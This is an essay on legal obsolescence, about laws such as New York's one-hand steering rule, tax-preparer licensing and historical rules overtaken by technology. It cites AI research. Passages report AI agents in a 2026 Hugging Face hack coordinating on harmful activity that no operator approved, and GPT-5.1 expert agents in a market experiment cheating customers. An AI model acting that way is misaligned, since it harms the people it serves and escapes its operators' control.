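# Laws whose original rationale disappears when AI changes the underlying risk

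## When a law's original reason no longer holds

Many rules about roads, clinics and law offices exist because of human limits. Drivers get tired and look away, for example, and patients cannot easily tell a good doctor from a quack. When a machine takes over a task, the limit behind a rule may no longer apply, even though the rule stays in force. Legal scholars call this legal obsolescence, and they were writing about it by 1930. Artificial intelligence (AI) raises the problem in many areas at once because it can now do work that the law has reserved for people with certain qualities.

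### A hand on the wheel

New York has an unusually clear example. Section 1226 of its Vehicle and Traffic Law (New York State Senate, *Control of steering mechanism*) forbids anyone to operate a motor vehicle without at least one hand on the steering mechanism "at all times when the motor vehicle is in motion", though a disabled driver may use a prosthetic device or aid. Autoblog (2016) reported that no other state had such a requirement and dated New York's to 1971. It is probably older, because a 2019 New York State Senate bill cited the section as "amended" in 1971.

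The rule can be divided into a harm, a required act and a belief that connects them. The harm is a collision that a driver could have avoided by reacting in time. The act is keeping a hand on the wheel. The belief is that a person is driving and that nothing controls the car if that person lets go. Section 1226 does not state its purpose, so the harm and the belief are reconstructions. They follow *A First Approach to Legal Obsolescence in an Age of Technological Change* (Salvador, 2026), which takes the example from the legal scholar Kayleen Manwaring.

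A rule's rationale is the reason for making it, usually a harm to prevent. Its factual premise is the belief about the world that must be true for the rule to serve that rationale. Collisions are as harmful as ever, so the rationale of section 1226 still holds, but whether its premise holds depends on the car. In an ordinary car it does. In a car that steers itself but may ask the person to take over, the premise is perhaps half true, since a hand already on the wheel could save a moment. An automated driving system (ADS) is hardware and software that does the whole task of driving, at least under stated conditions. If a car with an ADS has nobody in the front seat, the premise fails because no one is there to hold the wheel.

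The one-hand rule is still in force, with an exception for testing. In 2017, FleetOwner reported, the state approved a one-year programme that relaxed the rule for demonstrations of self-driving technology, under police supervision, with at least $5 million of insurance and a licensed driver present. The legislature has since extended the programme. In January 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul proposed a pilot for driverless taxis outside New York City, set out in the New York State budget memorandum, but she withdrew the plan in February. Companies could still seek exemptions from the one-hand rule for testing but not for a commercial service, according to the radio station WGY (2026) in *Hochul Removes Self-Driving Car Expansion From State Budget*. The New York State Legislature's final budget bill (2026) only moved the testing law's expiry date from April 2026 to April 2028. The legal website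 Public.Law, in *N.Y. Vehicle & Traffic Law Section 1226*, showed the section's wording unchanged on 28 February 2026. By September no company had approval to run driverless cars anywhere in the state, as Jefferson (2026) reported in *Waymo-Backed Group Wrangles Big Names to Sell Albany on Self-Driving Cars*.

In November 2026 New York banned certain fees for features already built into a car. *New York bans fees for built-in car features* (News 12 Westchester, 2026) lists hands-free driving systems among those features. The state now protects buyers from paying extra for a system that section 1226, read literally, forbids them to use hands-free.

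### Why the law regulates hands when it cares about control

Presumably the legislature wanted drivers to be in control of their cars, which requires attention. A police officer at the roadside cannot see attention but can, at least in principle, see whether a driver has a hand on the wheel, and the driver knows this without legal advice. Section 1226 is a proxy rule, which uses an easily checked fact to stand for a quality that is hard to check. Minimum ages and diplomas are similar proxies for maturity and competence.

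*Recurring Dilemmas* (Bennett Moses, 2007) uses an imaginary rule that every car must have anti-lock brakes to show why lawmakers don't simply legislate their goals. The rule favours one technology, so a careful drafter would require a stopping distance instead. But that would be unfair to a future car that stops slowly and bounces harmlessly off whatever it hits. The drafter could keep making the rule more general until it required everyone to act so as to preserve human life, but no car maker could use such a law and no court could sensibly apply it. Lawmakers settle on a more specific rule because people need to understand it and judges need to apply it, and often because it was the compromise they could get through.

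The drawback is that a rule may not match the harm it is meant to prevent. It is over-inclusive when it catches conduct that does not cause the harm, and under-inclusive when it misses conduct that does. Bennett Moses uses the classroom example of a ban on vehicles in a park, enacted to keep the park quiet. The ban covers silent vehicles but misses a noisy craft hovering above the park. The hand rule is also both under- and over-inclusive. A driver who reads a phone with one hand on the wheel complies with it. In 2016 Joseph Robach, who then chaired the state senate's transportation committee, feared that police could use the rule to ticket people for using assisted parking or Tesla's Autopilot, Autoblog reported.

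Lawmakers usually accept some mismatch between a rule and its purpose to keep the rule clear, but they haven't weighed the mismatch that a new technology creates later. That mismatch can be partial or complete. Bennett Moses observes that if some vehicles become silent, the park ban is over-inclusive with respect to noise, and if all of them do, the whole rule may be an anachronism. Section 1226 is over-inclusive for now. As long as people steer most of the cars in New York, its premise fails for only one class of vehicle, which is a better reason for an exception than for repeal. The sponsors of the 2019 bill wanted such an exception for drivers with an automation system engaged. A New York State Senate bill of 2025 would exempt fully autonomous vehicles and automated driving systems from section 1226. Under either approach, drivers of ordinary cars would still have to keep hold of the wheel.

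### What makes a law obsolete

Lawyers use the word "obsolete" freely but seldom define it. Salvador, of FGV São Paulo Law School, searched four databases in English, Portuguese and Spanish for scholarship that applied the word to legal rules, followed up the references, and found 62 works published between 1930 and 2024. Only a handful defined it. Some definitions were too vague to use, such as a rule that "can no longer be justified", and others were too narrow, such as a rule no longer worth the cost of enforcing. The judge and scholar Guido Calabresi defined an obsolete statute as one that would lack support in today's legislature, but he meant that definition for courts to use. Salvador therefore examined the cases that scholars had called obsolete and asked what they had in common.

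His answer is that a rule is obsolete when changed circumstances have made its underlying assumptions false and it has therefore become "less likely to produce predominantly desirable social effects". He finds four ways for this to happen, and one rule can suffer from several of them:

1. Lower efficacy. People stop obeying, or the authorities can no longer make them. Cheap copying over the internet did this to copyright law.
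2. Lower effectiveness. People obey, but obedience no longer achieves the aim. American wiretapping law protected messages in transit, so a court found no violation of it when the Secret Service seized a computer and read the e-mail stored there.
3. Expired purpose. The problem itself has gone, as when paternity tests removed the doubt behind the old legal presumption that a husband was the father.
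4. Harmful operation. The rule works as it always did and now does damage. A landowner's rights once reached "up to the heavens", which troubled nobody until there were aeroplanes.

Section 1226 belongs under expired purpose when a car has no driver, because there are no human reactions to speed up. It may also belong under harmful operation. If driverless cars injure fewer people than human drivers do, as the robotaxi company Waymo claims, then a rule that keeps them off the road leads to more injuries.

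The definition of obsolescence depends on a rule's effects, so a rule can lose its original reason without becoming obsolete. Jefferson reported that labour unions, safety advocates and a drivers' group backed by Uber all opposed Hochul's plan. A taxi driver may want to keep section 1226 to protect jobs, without having any view about reaction times. Crash statistics cannot settle whether protecting jobs is a good enough reason for a traffic rule. Salvador accepts this, arguing that calling a rule obsolete takes both evidence and a judgement about which effects are desirable. People who disagree about what a rule is for will therefore disagree about whether it is obsolete. Finding a rule obsolete also does not oblige anyone to change it, since revision has drawbacks and there may be no better rule available.

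Salvador's survey of what scholars have called obsolete is good evidence of how they use the word, but it doesn't show how many laws are obsolete. He also says that he has not yet made the four pathways measurable.

The most developed earlier account, by Bennett Moses, describes three ways technology can make a law obsolete. In the first, people largely stop doing what the law regulates. Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 with digital tape in mind, but most digital copying then moved to the internet, which the Act didn't cover. In the second, technology changes the facts that justified the rule. Radio regulation in the 1920s gave stations exclusive frequencies because two transmitters on the same frequency interfered with each other, but engineers have since found ways for stations to share. In the third, enforcement becomes too expensive, as when radar detectors help speeding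 drivers avoid the police.

Salvador objects that Bennett Moses's three routes overlap, because a rule that costs too much to enforce, or that governs something nobody does any more, is hard to justify for that reason. He replaces them with a single question about effects, and his concept is wider than hers. It includes the e-mail case, which would fit more naturally in her scheme under the separate problem of under-inclusiveness. It has a separate category for rules that still work but have become harmful. It also covers any change of circumstances, including a change in morals, whereas she considered only technological change.

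The wider concept is better for deciding what to do about a rule, because it requires asking what the rule does now, but Bennett Moses's second route is more useful for finding rules that may have lost their rationale. A companion essay, *Why Have a Theory of Law and Technological Change?* (Bennett Moses, 2007), describes this route as the case of rules resting on "a premise that no longer exists". This is the failure to expect when a law assumes a human limit that a machine does not share. Such a rule may still be worth keeping. In her radio example, she grants that exclusive frequencies may remain the best arrangement for other reasons.

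### Gaps, delays and old mistakes

People who complain that the law is behind the times often mean something other than an obsolete rule, such as the lack of any rule. When in vitro fertilisation arrived, for example, most jurisdictions had no criminal penalty for stealing an embryo, as Bennett Moses notes. A gap like this calls for a new rule, whereas an obsolete rule still applies and needs to be changed, reinterpreted or removed.

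Regulatory lag is a process, the slow official response to change. New York's delay over section 1226 is an example. Legislators were concerned about the section in 2016, a New York State Senate bill proposed repealing it in 2017, and further bills followed in 2019 and 2025. Whether section 1226 was still sound during that time is a separate question, because a legislature could also be slow to act on a sound rule.

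Delay matters more because a government can revive a statute it has ignored for decades and enforce it as it pleases, against people who are used to it going unenforced. This was a major concern in the older scholarship that Salvador reviews.

Anyone who says that AI has destroyed a law's reason should first show that the reason was once sound, because some rules were flawed from the start. Bennett Moses separates the two cases by blame. Lawmakers are at fault if a rule was unclear or badly aimed when it passed, but not if they failed to foresee a machine. The hand rule is a less secure example of a lost rationale than it looks. It sounds sensible for the cars of 1971, but if every other state managed without one, it may never have prevented many crashes. In that case, self-driving cars have only drawn attention to a rule that was already doing little.

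Most old laws apply to new machines without trouble, and the problem is easy to overestimate. Bennett Moses points out that nobody thinks traffic rules lapsed when cars got electric windows, and that a Massachusetts court readily accepted a name typed at the end of an e-mail as a signature, because earlier courts had accepted one at the end of a telegram.

### Which human limits AI can change

Lawmakers base rules on a fairly small number of limits. Attention fails, which is why laws require drivers to keep a hand on the wheel. Skill takes time to acquire, which is part of the case for minimum ages. Knowledge is scarce and hard for laypeople to judge, so doctors and lawyers need licences. Some people cheat. Checking any of this person by person is expensive, which is why proxy rules exist. AI affects these limits very unevenly. The clearest case is attention, since software does not get drowsy,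 though it can fail where an alert person would not. Jefferson reports, for example, that Waymo has acknowledged repeated failures by its cars to stop for school buses loading children in Austin, Texas. AI's effect on the limits of skill and knowledge depends on the task, and competence at one task is poor evidence of competence at another.

How hard it is to check compliance may turn out to matter as much as any of these, because AI can make checking easier without taking over the task. A camera that reliably detected whether a driver was watching the road would weaken the case for the hand rule even in a car that a person steers, since the law could then require attention directly. Honesty is the hardest to classify. Rodney Stanford of the American Council of the Blind of New York complains that some human drivers refuse blind passengers because of their service dogs. He told Streetsblog,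 which published Jefferson's report, that robot taxis "will obey the laws". But the company that programs a robot taxi still has fares to protect, even though the taxi itself does not, so a rule against that kind of cheating would still be needed, with the company as its target.

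## How to test whether the reason has gone

It is tempting to declare a licence pointless as soon as a program passes the profession's own exam. But an exam result leaves out most of what a legislature needs to know, including who would use the program and what else the licence does. A fuller test has four steps:

1. State the rule's factual premise precisely enough for evidence to show it false. "Professionals are safer" won't do. "Customers of unlicensed tax preparers suffer costly errors five times as often" will.
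2. Measure the risk now that AI is available, for the people and uses that the rule really covers.
3. List the rule's other purposes.
4. Ask whether the risk has vanished, shrunk or moved to someone else.

If the risk has vanished and the rule has no other purpose, the rule can go. If the risk has moved, or somebody else is now better able to prevent it, the rule probably has the wrong target. Bennett Moses gives a railway example. In 1842 an American court left an injured railway worker to bear his own loss, partly on the theory that this would make workers more careful and everyone safer. Power brakes and automatic couplers later put the companies in a better position than the workers to prevent injuries. In 1893 Congress required certain safety equipment and stopped companies that lacked it from arguing that their workers had accepted the risk.

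### Weighing a rule that still does some good

If the risk has only shrunk, the answer depends on what the rule costs. Keep the rule if

n(h₀ − h₁)L > C

Here n is the number of services a year, h₀ is the rate of harm without the rule, h₁ is the rate with it, L is the average loss per harm, and C is the rule's yearly cost, including the value of services that people go without because of it. Judges weigh similar quantities under the Hand formula when they decide whether somebody was careless.

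In a hypothetical state, only licensed preparers may complete other people's tax returns. The figures here are invented. The licence covers one million returns a year. Unlicensed preparers would make a harmful error in 5% of them, against 1% for licensed preparers, so the licence prevents 40,000 errors a year. At $10,000 an error, that saves $400 million. The licence costs the public $150 million in higher fees and in help that people do without, so it is well worth having.

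Then tax software that anyone can use becomes available, and the rate of harm without the licence (h₀) drops to 1.2%. The licence now prevents 2,000 errors and saves $20 million, so on these figures the state should repeal it. Licensed preparers are still slightly better than the software, but the advantage is too small to justify the licence's cost. The licence breaks even when h₀ is 2.5%.

h₀ is how often customers would come to harm if the licence were abolished. This can differ from the software's error rate because some customers would hire a cheap preparer who doesn't use the software. If 40% did so, and those preparers still made errors in 5% of returns, h₀ would be about 2.7% and the licence would be worth keeping, though exempting the software and keeping the licence for people might be better still. A trial on salaried customers with simple returns would be weak evidence of the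 harm to farmers with complicated ones. A count of unhappy customers would miss harm shifted to others, such as the revenue the treasury would lose if a program pleased its users by understating their tax.

The rule's other purposes also belong on the left-hand side. Bennett Moses points out that a rule often has several goals. Her ban on vehicles in the park might protect the environment and win votes as well as keep the park quiet. The imaginary tax licence might give the revenue office a register of people to question about fraud. Once the software has arrived, such benefits would have to be worth more than $130 million a year to justify keeping the licence. Nobody can price them exactly, but the licence's defenders can at least see how much they are claiming.

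### One fault, 100,000 victims

So far the example has assumed that errors are independent. If a million returns each had an independent 1.2% chance of going wrong, about 12,000 would go wrong, and the total would rarely differ from that by more than a few hundred. But if one program completes most of the returns, a single fault can spoil a tenth of them at once.

Suppose there is a 15% chance each year of a software fault that harms 100,000 people, and that the licence would prevent it. At $10,000 per person, the expected loss is $150 million a year. The licence also prevents $20 million in losses from ordinary errors, so it now saves $170 million a year and is justified again.

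In most years the fault would not happen, so the records would not show it. If the fault has a 15% chance of happening each year, there is a 44% chance of five years in a row without it. An agency would measure a harm rate of 1.2% in each of those years, although the long-run average is 2.7%, and could wrongly repeal the licence despite having five years of good data. But anyone can justify any rule by imagining a big enough disaster, and if the yearly chance is 12%, the licence in the example fails the test again. A defender who relies on a rare disaster should therefore give some evidence that it could happen at roughly the stated odds and that the rule would stop it.

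AI models often make the same mistakes, which limits how much using programs from several companies spreads the risk. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. This overlap also makes it unreliable to estimate h₀ by having one model grade another. Models acting as judges overrated weaker models, because they marked a wrong answer as right whenever they had made the same mistake.

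Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, warns that any finding of excessive agreement depends on how one expects independent models to behave and on which models and questions one compares. A baseline of one third assumes that all the wrong answers are equally tempting, but some questions have a wrong answer that would mislead careful people too. For a licensing rule, the useful comparison is whether most licensed humans would make the same mistake.

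More variety among models helps somewhat. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested 38 models and assembled panels of five models that differed in how they produced text. By majority vote, these panels gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than equally capable panels. The paper also cites a real case of near-identical systems failing together, the 2026 hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hundreds of AI agents coordinated on harmful activity that no operator had approved, and few refused. Test questions and one hack are not enough to establish the 15% in the example, but they make it unreasonable to put the chance at zero.

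### A person using AI

The example also assumed that the licence would prevent the software fault. It would if licensed preparers worked out the returns themselves or checked the program's results independently. If they run the same program and sign whatever it produces, the fault reaches the same 100,000 people and the licence again saves $20 million. For the licence to break even, the preparers would have to prevent about 87% of the damage.

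Professionals can also use AI well, which lowers h₁. If licensed preparers using the software cut their error rate to 0.5%, the licence would save $70 million from ordinary errors rather than $20 million, which is still less than it costs. Comparing AI alone with a professional who doesn't use it is therefore poor evidence about the licence. The test should compare what customers would do with AI if the licence were abolished with what licensed professionals do with it now.

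Combining a human with an AI can change honesty as well as skill. Erlei (2025, *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*) ran experimental markets in which experts sold treatments to customers who could not tell what they needed. An expert could cheat by giving too little treatment, giving too much, or charging for work not done. Markets in which humans bought from AI experts generally did worse than all-human ones. Erlei then let human experts hand their decisions to an AI and choose its aims, such as maximising the expert's own profit or everyone's gains. These markets did better than all-human ones when customers could see the AI's aims, but the improvement disappeared when the aims were hidden.

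Every expert in these markets diagnosed every problem perfectly and at no cost. All the harm came from incentives, so a test that measures only an AI's accuracy would have shown no risk.

### The case that technology dissolves regulation

Foldvary and Klein argue in their 2003 essay collection, *The Half-Life of Policy Rationales*, that the case for many public policies weakens as technology advances. Economists usually justify regulation by pointing to something that markets do badly, often because of a cost. Collecting tolls on a private road was once expensive, and so was finding out whether a mechanic was any good. Technology lowers such costs, so people can solve more of these problems without the government. In the inequality, h₀ falls by itself while C remains.

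*How Advances in Technology Keep Reducing Interventionist Policy Rationales* (Foldvary and Hammer, 2015) updates the argument and applies it to four standard justifications: public goods, unequal information, harm to third parties and monopoly. Unequal information matters most for licences. Foldvary and Hammer say that customers want assurance as much as information, and that the internet supplies both cheaply through reviews, ratings and return policies. Angie's List, a review service, covers plumbers and painters, who already need licences in most places, and they take this as a sign that customers want more than regulators provide. The example is weaker evidence that reviews could replace licences, because those customers had both reviews and licensing.

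Foldvary and Klein also argue that technology makes society more complex faster than it improves officials' knowledge, so officials become less able to improve on people's voluntary choices (reprinted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day*, 2016). They make an exception for "the most clear-cut cases of systemic harm", such as air pollution. A software fault that affects many users at once may be another such case. Under a theory that Kleinberg and Raghavan set out in 2021, summarised in *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), a scoring method can look like the best choice to each user and still leave society worse off if everyone adopts it, because its failures coincide. A customer choosing tax software has no reason to consider the risk that it will fail for many people at once.

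### New information gaps

AI can also make quality harder to judge, which is a problem for anyone who relies on more accessible information to replace a rule. Before AI could write job applications, a carefully tailored one helped employers on Freelancer.com, a website for hiring people for short jobs, identify good workers, who were more willing to make the effort. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) found that a noticeably more tailored application was worth as much to a coder as cutting the asking price by $26, on bids that ran from $30 to $250. After AI writing tools spread, employers' willingness to pay for tailoring fell sharply. Galdin and Silbert then simulated a market in which applications carried no information, and found that employers hired the ablest fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Online reviews may lose value in the same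 way, because AI makes them easy to write too.

Trading histories may not keep sellers honest either. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) had copies of GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, play both experts and customers for 16 rounds. The customers looked at prices, ignored the experts' incentives, and kept buying as prices fell. The experts kept cheating unless instructed to care about others. Letting customers recognise experts they had dealt with before made little difference. But each customer had access only to its own history with an expert, so the experiment did not test the public reviews that Foldvary and Hammer rely on.

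Foldvary and Klein's side can fairly reply that people adapt. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied the same website after it introduced an AI writing tool. The link between tailored letters and employers' replies fell by 52%, but employers began to pay more attention to workers' records on the site. Cui and colleagues found no change in total hiring, wages or job completion, which is somewhat reassuring, though they call this result preliminary. However, records favour established workers over newcomers, and Galdin and Silbert estimate that visible characteristics such as reputation explain only about 3% of the differences in ability.

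A new information gap need not justify the old rule. A licence for human tax preparers does nothing about fake reviews. In Erlei's experiments, making experts responsible for solving the customer's problem kept the market working, and so did disclosing an AI's aims. Neither remedy requires experts to hold a diploma. Standard theory predicts that the total gains in such a market double, from 12 points to 24, when experts must solve the problem. But liability worked so well partly because experts in the experiment could not escape it, and Erlei acknowledges that it is enforced imperfectly in real markets. If customers cannot prove that an expert cheated them, a licence that screens experts in advance may still be justified.

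### Chesterton's fence

A reformer can get this arithmetic right and still leave something out. The principle known as *Chesterton's fence* comes from G. K. Chesterton's *The Thing* (1929), in which a reformer sees no use for a fence across a road and wants to clear it away. A wiser reformer tells him to go and think, and says he may be allowed to destroy the fence once he can explain what it is for.

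The old presumption that a husband was the father of his wife's children shows why this is good advice. Paternity tests seemed to make it pointless, but Bennett Moses suggests that it also protected marriages and children, and that it may still be right to limit a husband's power to use a DNA test to disown a child. She adds that such a limit would need its own rationale.

Chesterton's principle is weaker as an argument for keeping a rule, because it permits removal once the reformer understands why the rule exists. Sometimes that understanding strengthens the case for removal. Foldvary, in the Mercatus Center's *Government Intervention Is Becoming Obsolete*, attributes much regulation to pressure from special interests. If tax preparers lobbied for their licence requirement to keep out competitors, that purpose is no reason to keep it.

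The search for forgotten purposes also has to end at some point. Some statutes, such as New York's one-hand rule, give no reason, and the people who voted for them may be dead. In the tax example, each year of delay costs a net $130 million if there is no danger of a shared fault. That cost is justified for a thorough search of the records and perhaps a trial repeal in one district, but it is high for simply waiting in case someone thinks of another purpose.

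Lawmakers could record a rule's purposes when they pass it, so that their successors don't have to search for them. The Mercatus Center's *When Technology Makes Regulations Obsolete* goes further and proposes regulations that expire when their justification disappears. Such a regulation would need a complete list of its purposes, or it would expire when the first one disappeared, even if others still applied.

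## What happened to earlier rules overtaken by technology

Earlier technologies also undermined the factual premises of laws, including motor cars, modern medicine, reliable jet engines, diesel locomotives, safer petrol pumps and blood tests. In most of these cases, somebody found a second reason for keeping the old rule.

### A man walking ahead of the engine

Britain's Locomotives Act of 1865 regulated steam traction engines of up to 14 tons, which farmers and contractors used for ploughing and haulage. People often remember it as a foolish attempt to hold back the motor car, though there were no motor cars at the time. The Act's premise was that traction engines made horses bolt. It required a crew of three, one of whom had to walk at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag, warn riders and help horses past. It also cut the speed limit from ten miles an hour to four in the country, and from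 five to two in towns.

The Act's supporters saw it partly as a relaxation, because it let engines travel by day if a man on foot accompanied them. An Act of 1861 had let the Home Secretary restrict engines wherever local authorities complained, and in several districts he had allowed them to run only at night. Lord Hardwicke said that these orders had almost put a stop to a valuable machine, according to *Second Reading*, Hansard's official report of the Lords debate. Lord Kinnaird, who owned two engines and had farms five miles apart, expected to give up the engines if the night rule applied to him.

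Members disagreed from the start about whether engines frightened horses. Lord Caithness told the Lords that he had driven an engine 160 miles without frightening a single horse, though he had no doubt frightened many people. In the Commons, Hansard reported, Colonel Sykes thought horses were more afraid of the heaps of stones beside the road, while the Home Secretary said there had been fatal accidents. Members argued mostly from anecdote, then voted 73 to 35 for the man to walk 60 yards ahead rather than 100.

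By 1877 horses had had time to get used to the engines. Colonel Chaplin, proposing a new bill, told the Commons that even opponents of the engines had admitted this to a select committee in 1873. He added that the red flag itself frightened horses (Hansard). Another member replied that 12 of the committee's 15 witnesses had an interest in promoting engines. Parliament dropped the flag in 1878 but still required someone to walk ahead of the engine, now by only 20 yards, and help horses past, as a minister explained in 1883 (Hansard).

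When light motor cars appeared in the 1880s, the old law covered them too, because it applied to anything propelled by steam "or other mechanical power". The ministers repealing it gave different accounts of what it required, according to Hansard. Lord Harris told the Lords in April 1896 that the courts had applied it even to a motor tricycle, which needed three attendants, one of them 40 yards in front with a flag. Two months later Henry Chaplin, the minister responsible, told the Commons that the distance was 20 yards, again with a flag. Parliament had abolished the flag requirement 18 years earlier, although some counties had kept it in their byelaws.

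Members in these debates worried about what ratepayers would spend on damaged roads, the livelihoods of London's cabmen, and horse breeding in Ireland. Hardly anyone defended the rule on the grounds that vehicles frightened horses. Lord Harris admitted that the government had drafted its bill "in the dark", since Britain had no experience of light vehicles. This was largely because the rule made such experience almost impossible to get, so evidence had to come from abroad. The former minister A. J. Mundella told the Commons that he had seen cars running in France without accidents, and he urged Parliament to leave speeds and wheel widths to regulations that officials could change as the machines improved.

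The UK's *Locomotives on Highways Act 1896* exempted vehicles that weighed less than three tons and gave off no visible smoke from earlier rules on road locomotives. It treated them as carriages, required a lamp and a bell, and set a speed limit of 14 miles an hour, which the Local Government Board could lower. Three days after the Act became law on 14 August, a car killed Bridget Driscoll at the Crystal Palace in London, the first recorded death of a pedestrian hit by a car in Britain. Cars needed rules about drivers rather than startled horses, and in 1903 Parliament introduced car registration and driving licences and raised the speed limit to 20 miles an hour.

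### A year and a day

Under the old common law, nobody could be guilty of homicide if the victim lived more than a year and a day after the injury. Three explanations have been offered for this rule, and none applies today. The usual explanation is that medieval doctors could not tell whether an old wound had caused a later death. The Virginia State Crime Commission's *Year-and-a-Day-Rule* (2002) adds that juries had to rely on their own knowledge because they could not hear expert witnesses, and that the time limit softened a law that punished every kind of homicide with death.

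However, the rule probably wasn't adopted for these reasons. *The Year and a Day Rule in Homicide* (Wan, 1997), written for the Law Reform Commission of Hong Kong, traces it to a 1278 statute that limited the time in which a victim's relatives could bring a private prosecution. One legal historian Wan cites thinks it became a general homicide rule by accident. Another suggests it began as nearly the opposite, a presumption that the wound had caused the death if the victim died within the period. Lawyers may have added the medical premise later. The rule is therefore a less clear example of a lost rationale than modern judges suggest, although medicine did remove the only good reason anyone could still give for it.

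Medicine also made the rule harmful, because life support kept victims alive past the deadline. Pamela Banyard spent 18 months in a coma after a robbery and died in 1988. Her attacker received ten years for attempted murder and robbery. Wan notes that he would have received a life sentence if she had died after 11 months. Michael Gibson died after 16 months in a coma, and his attacker received two years for causing grievous bodily harm. Nobody disputed the cause of death in either case.

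English officials knew about the problem with the year-and-a-day rule well before Parliament abolished it. In 1980 the Criminal Law Revision Committee accepted that medical advances had arguably made the rule unnecessary, but recommended keeping it because it would be wrong to leave a person "almost indefinitely at risk of prosecution for murder". In 1989 a House of Lords committee on murder declined to recommend abolition because the rule also covered manslaughter and assisting suicide, which were outside its terms of reference. *Move to end year-and-a-day rule for murder* (Ward, 1995) reported that the Law Commission, the government's law reform adviser, had examined the whole rule and in February 1995 recommended abolishing it. The Home Secretary agreed that July (Hansard, 1995), and Parliament abolished the rule the following year.

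The 1980 committee had a reasonable concern about late prosecutions, and Parliament found a narrower way to address it. The UK Parliament's *Law Reform (Year and a Day Rule) Act 1996* requires the Attorney General to approve a homicide prosecution if the victim died more than three years after the injury, or if a court has already convicted the defendant of an offence connected with the death. The Attorney General now decides whether a charge is too stale, whereas the old rule prevented stale charges by treating the injury as if it had not caused the death.

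In many US states, courts abolished the year-and-a-day rule, which barred a murder conviction if the victim died more than a year and a day after the attack. Wilbert Rogers stabbed James Bowdery in Tennessee in May 1994, and Bowdery died 15 months later after a coma. Tennessee's highest court abolished the rule in 1999 and upheld Rogers's murder conviction. Rogers objected that the judges had retroactively taken away his defence, but the US Supreme Court rejected his argument by five votes to four in *Rogers v. Tennessee* (2001). The majority opinion (reproduced on FindLaw) calls the rule "without question obsolete" and notes that Tennessee courts had never decided a murder prosecution on the basis of it.

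That last fact helps explain why the rule survived so long. The Virginia State Crime Commission counted at least 32 states that had dropped it, and attributed its long survival to rare use, which gave courts few chances to reject it. Few people have a reason to campaign against a rule like this until a killer benefits from it, and Wan could not find a single Hong Kong case that it had blocked.

### Two engines over the ocean

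In 1936 American regulators required airliners to stay within 100 miles of an airport. By 1953 the rule required twin-engined airliners to stay within 60 minutes of an airport when flying on one engine. AeroXplorer's *How ETOPS Changed Long-Haul Flying Forever* explains that piston engines failed often enough to be a concern. Regulators eventually exempted airliners with three or four engines because they had more engines to rely on if one failed. Air & Space Magazine's *Moments-Milestones Old Faithful* describes how twin-engined airliners crossing the Atlantic had to take indirect routes to stay near diversion airports in Iceland or Greenland.

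Jet engines turned out to be far more reliable. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, first let some twin-engine aircraft exceed the 60-minute limit in 1977, according to the Flight Safety Foundation (2007). In 1985 it started a formal programme, known as ETOPS, for longer flights. It could do this without asking Congress or rewriting the 60-minute rule, which already allowed it to authorise deviations. The FAA (2003) explained this when it proposed to put the programme into permanent regulations.

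Under *Appendix K* of the FAA's permanent regulations, one route to approval requires a combination of aircraft and engine to accumulate 250,000 engine-hours in worldwide service, though the agency may accept other experience in place of some of those hours. For diversions of up to 120 minutes, the engines' in-flight shutdown rate, averaged over a year, must normally be no more than 0.05 per 1,000 engine-hours, or one shutdown per 20,000 engine-hours.

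A rough calculation shows why this is reassuring. On a ten-hour flight, two engines run for a total of 20 engine-hours, so at the maximum permitted rate one of them shuts down on about one flight in 1,000. The other engine then has about a one in 10,000 chance of failing during a two-hour diversion. If the failures are independent, both happen on about one flight in ten million. But contaminated fuel, or the same maintenance mistake on both engines, could stop both at once, and a low average rate of single failures does not rule that out. The shared software fault in the tax example raised the same difficulty.

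Regulators asked for 12 to 24 months of proven reliability before each extension of the permitted diversion time. Boeing wanted its 777 approved for 180-minute diversions on the day of delivery, based on the aircraft's design and backup equipment. Air & Space Magazine reports that European regulators balked and held their own airlines to 120 minutes for a year. Boeing and the European regulators disagreed about whether evidence gathered before a machine enters service can replace a record of ordinary use.

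The review also showed that the rule, which had been too strict for twin-engined aircraft, was too lax in exempting larger ones. A fourth engine is little help if there is a fire in the hold. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007) gives cargo fires, loss of cabin pressure and running out of fuel as safety reasons for the final rule. The Flight Safety Foundation noted that the more significant changes applied to three- and four-engined aircraft, which had previously been outside the programme.

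### Firemen without fires

The fireman on a steam locomotive fed the fire and watched the boiler. Diesels have no fire to feed, but American railroads agreed with the firemen's union in 1937 to keep a fireman on most of them. Several states also had older "full-crew" laws that set the number of people on a train. The union argued that a second person in the cab kept a lookout and could take over if the driver fell ill. The railroads called keeping the firemen "featherbedding", meaning pay for unneeded work.

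A presidential commission largely sided with the railroads in 1962. In August 1963, with a national strike about to start, Congress sent the dispute to compulsory arbitration. In November, the arbitrators ruled that railroads could eventually do without about 90% of firemen in freight and yard service, but the ruling protected many of the men already employed. The dispute resumed when the two-year award expired. In 1972 the railroads and the union agreed to phase the job out as firemen retired or moved on.

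The arbitration left the state laws standing. Arkansas had passed its full-crew laws in 1907 and 1913, long before diesels were common, and a federal trial court struck them down as a costly burden with no real safety benefit. In 1968 the Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Brotherhood of Locomotive Firemen v. Chicago, Rock Island & Pacific Railroad*. The justices held that the evidence about safety was conflicting and that the state legislature should decide whether the extra safety was worth the money. The laws could therefore survive if the lookout argument was plausible enough for a legislature to believe.

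The railroads' complaint was not wholly fair, because a second lookout is useful. But a lookout doesn't need a fireman's training, and nobody designing a diesel crew from scratch would have based it on a steam engine's crew.

### Who may pump petrol

New Jersey banned self-service petrol in 1949 and Oregon did the same in 1951, on the premise that untrained drivers would start fires by spilling fuel, smoking or leaving their engines running. Pumps later gained automatic shut-off nozzles and emergency stop switches, and by 2023 drivers in 48 states had been filling their own tanks for decades without the fires that supporters of the bans feared. Self-service still carries a small risk, because a driver who gets back into the car can pick up a static charge and ignite the vapour on touching the nozzle.

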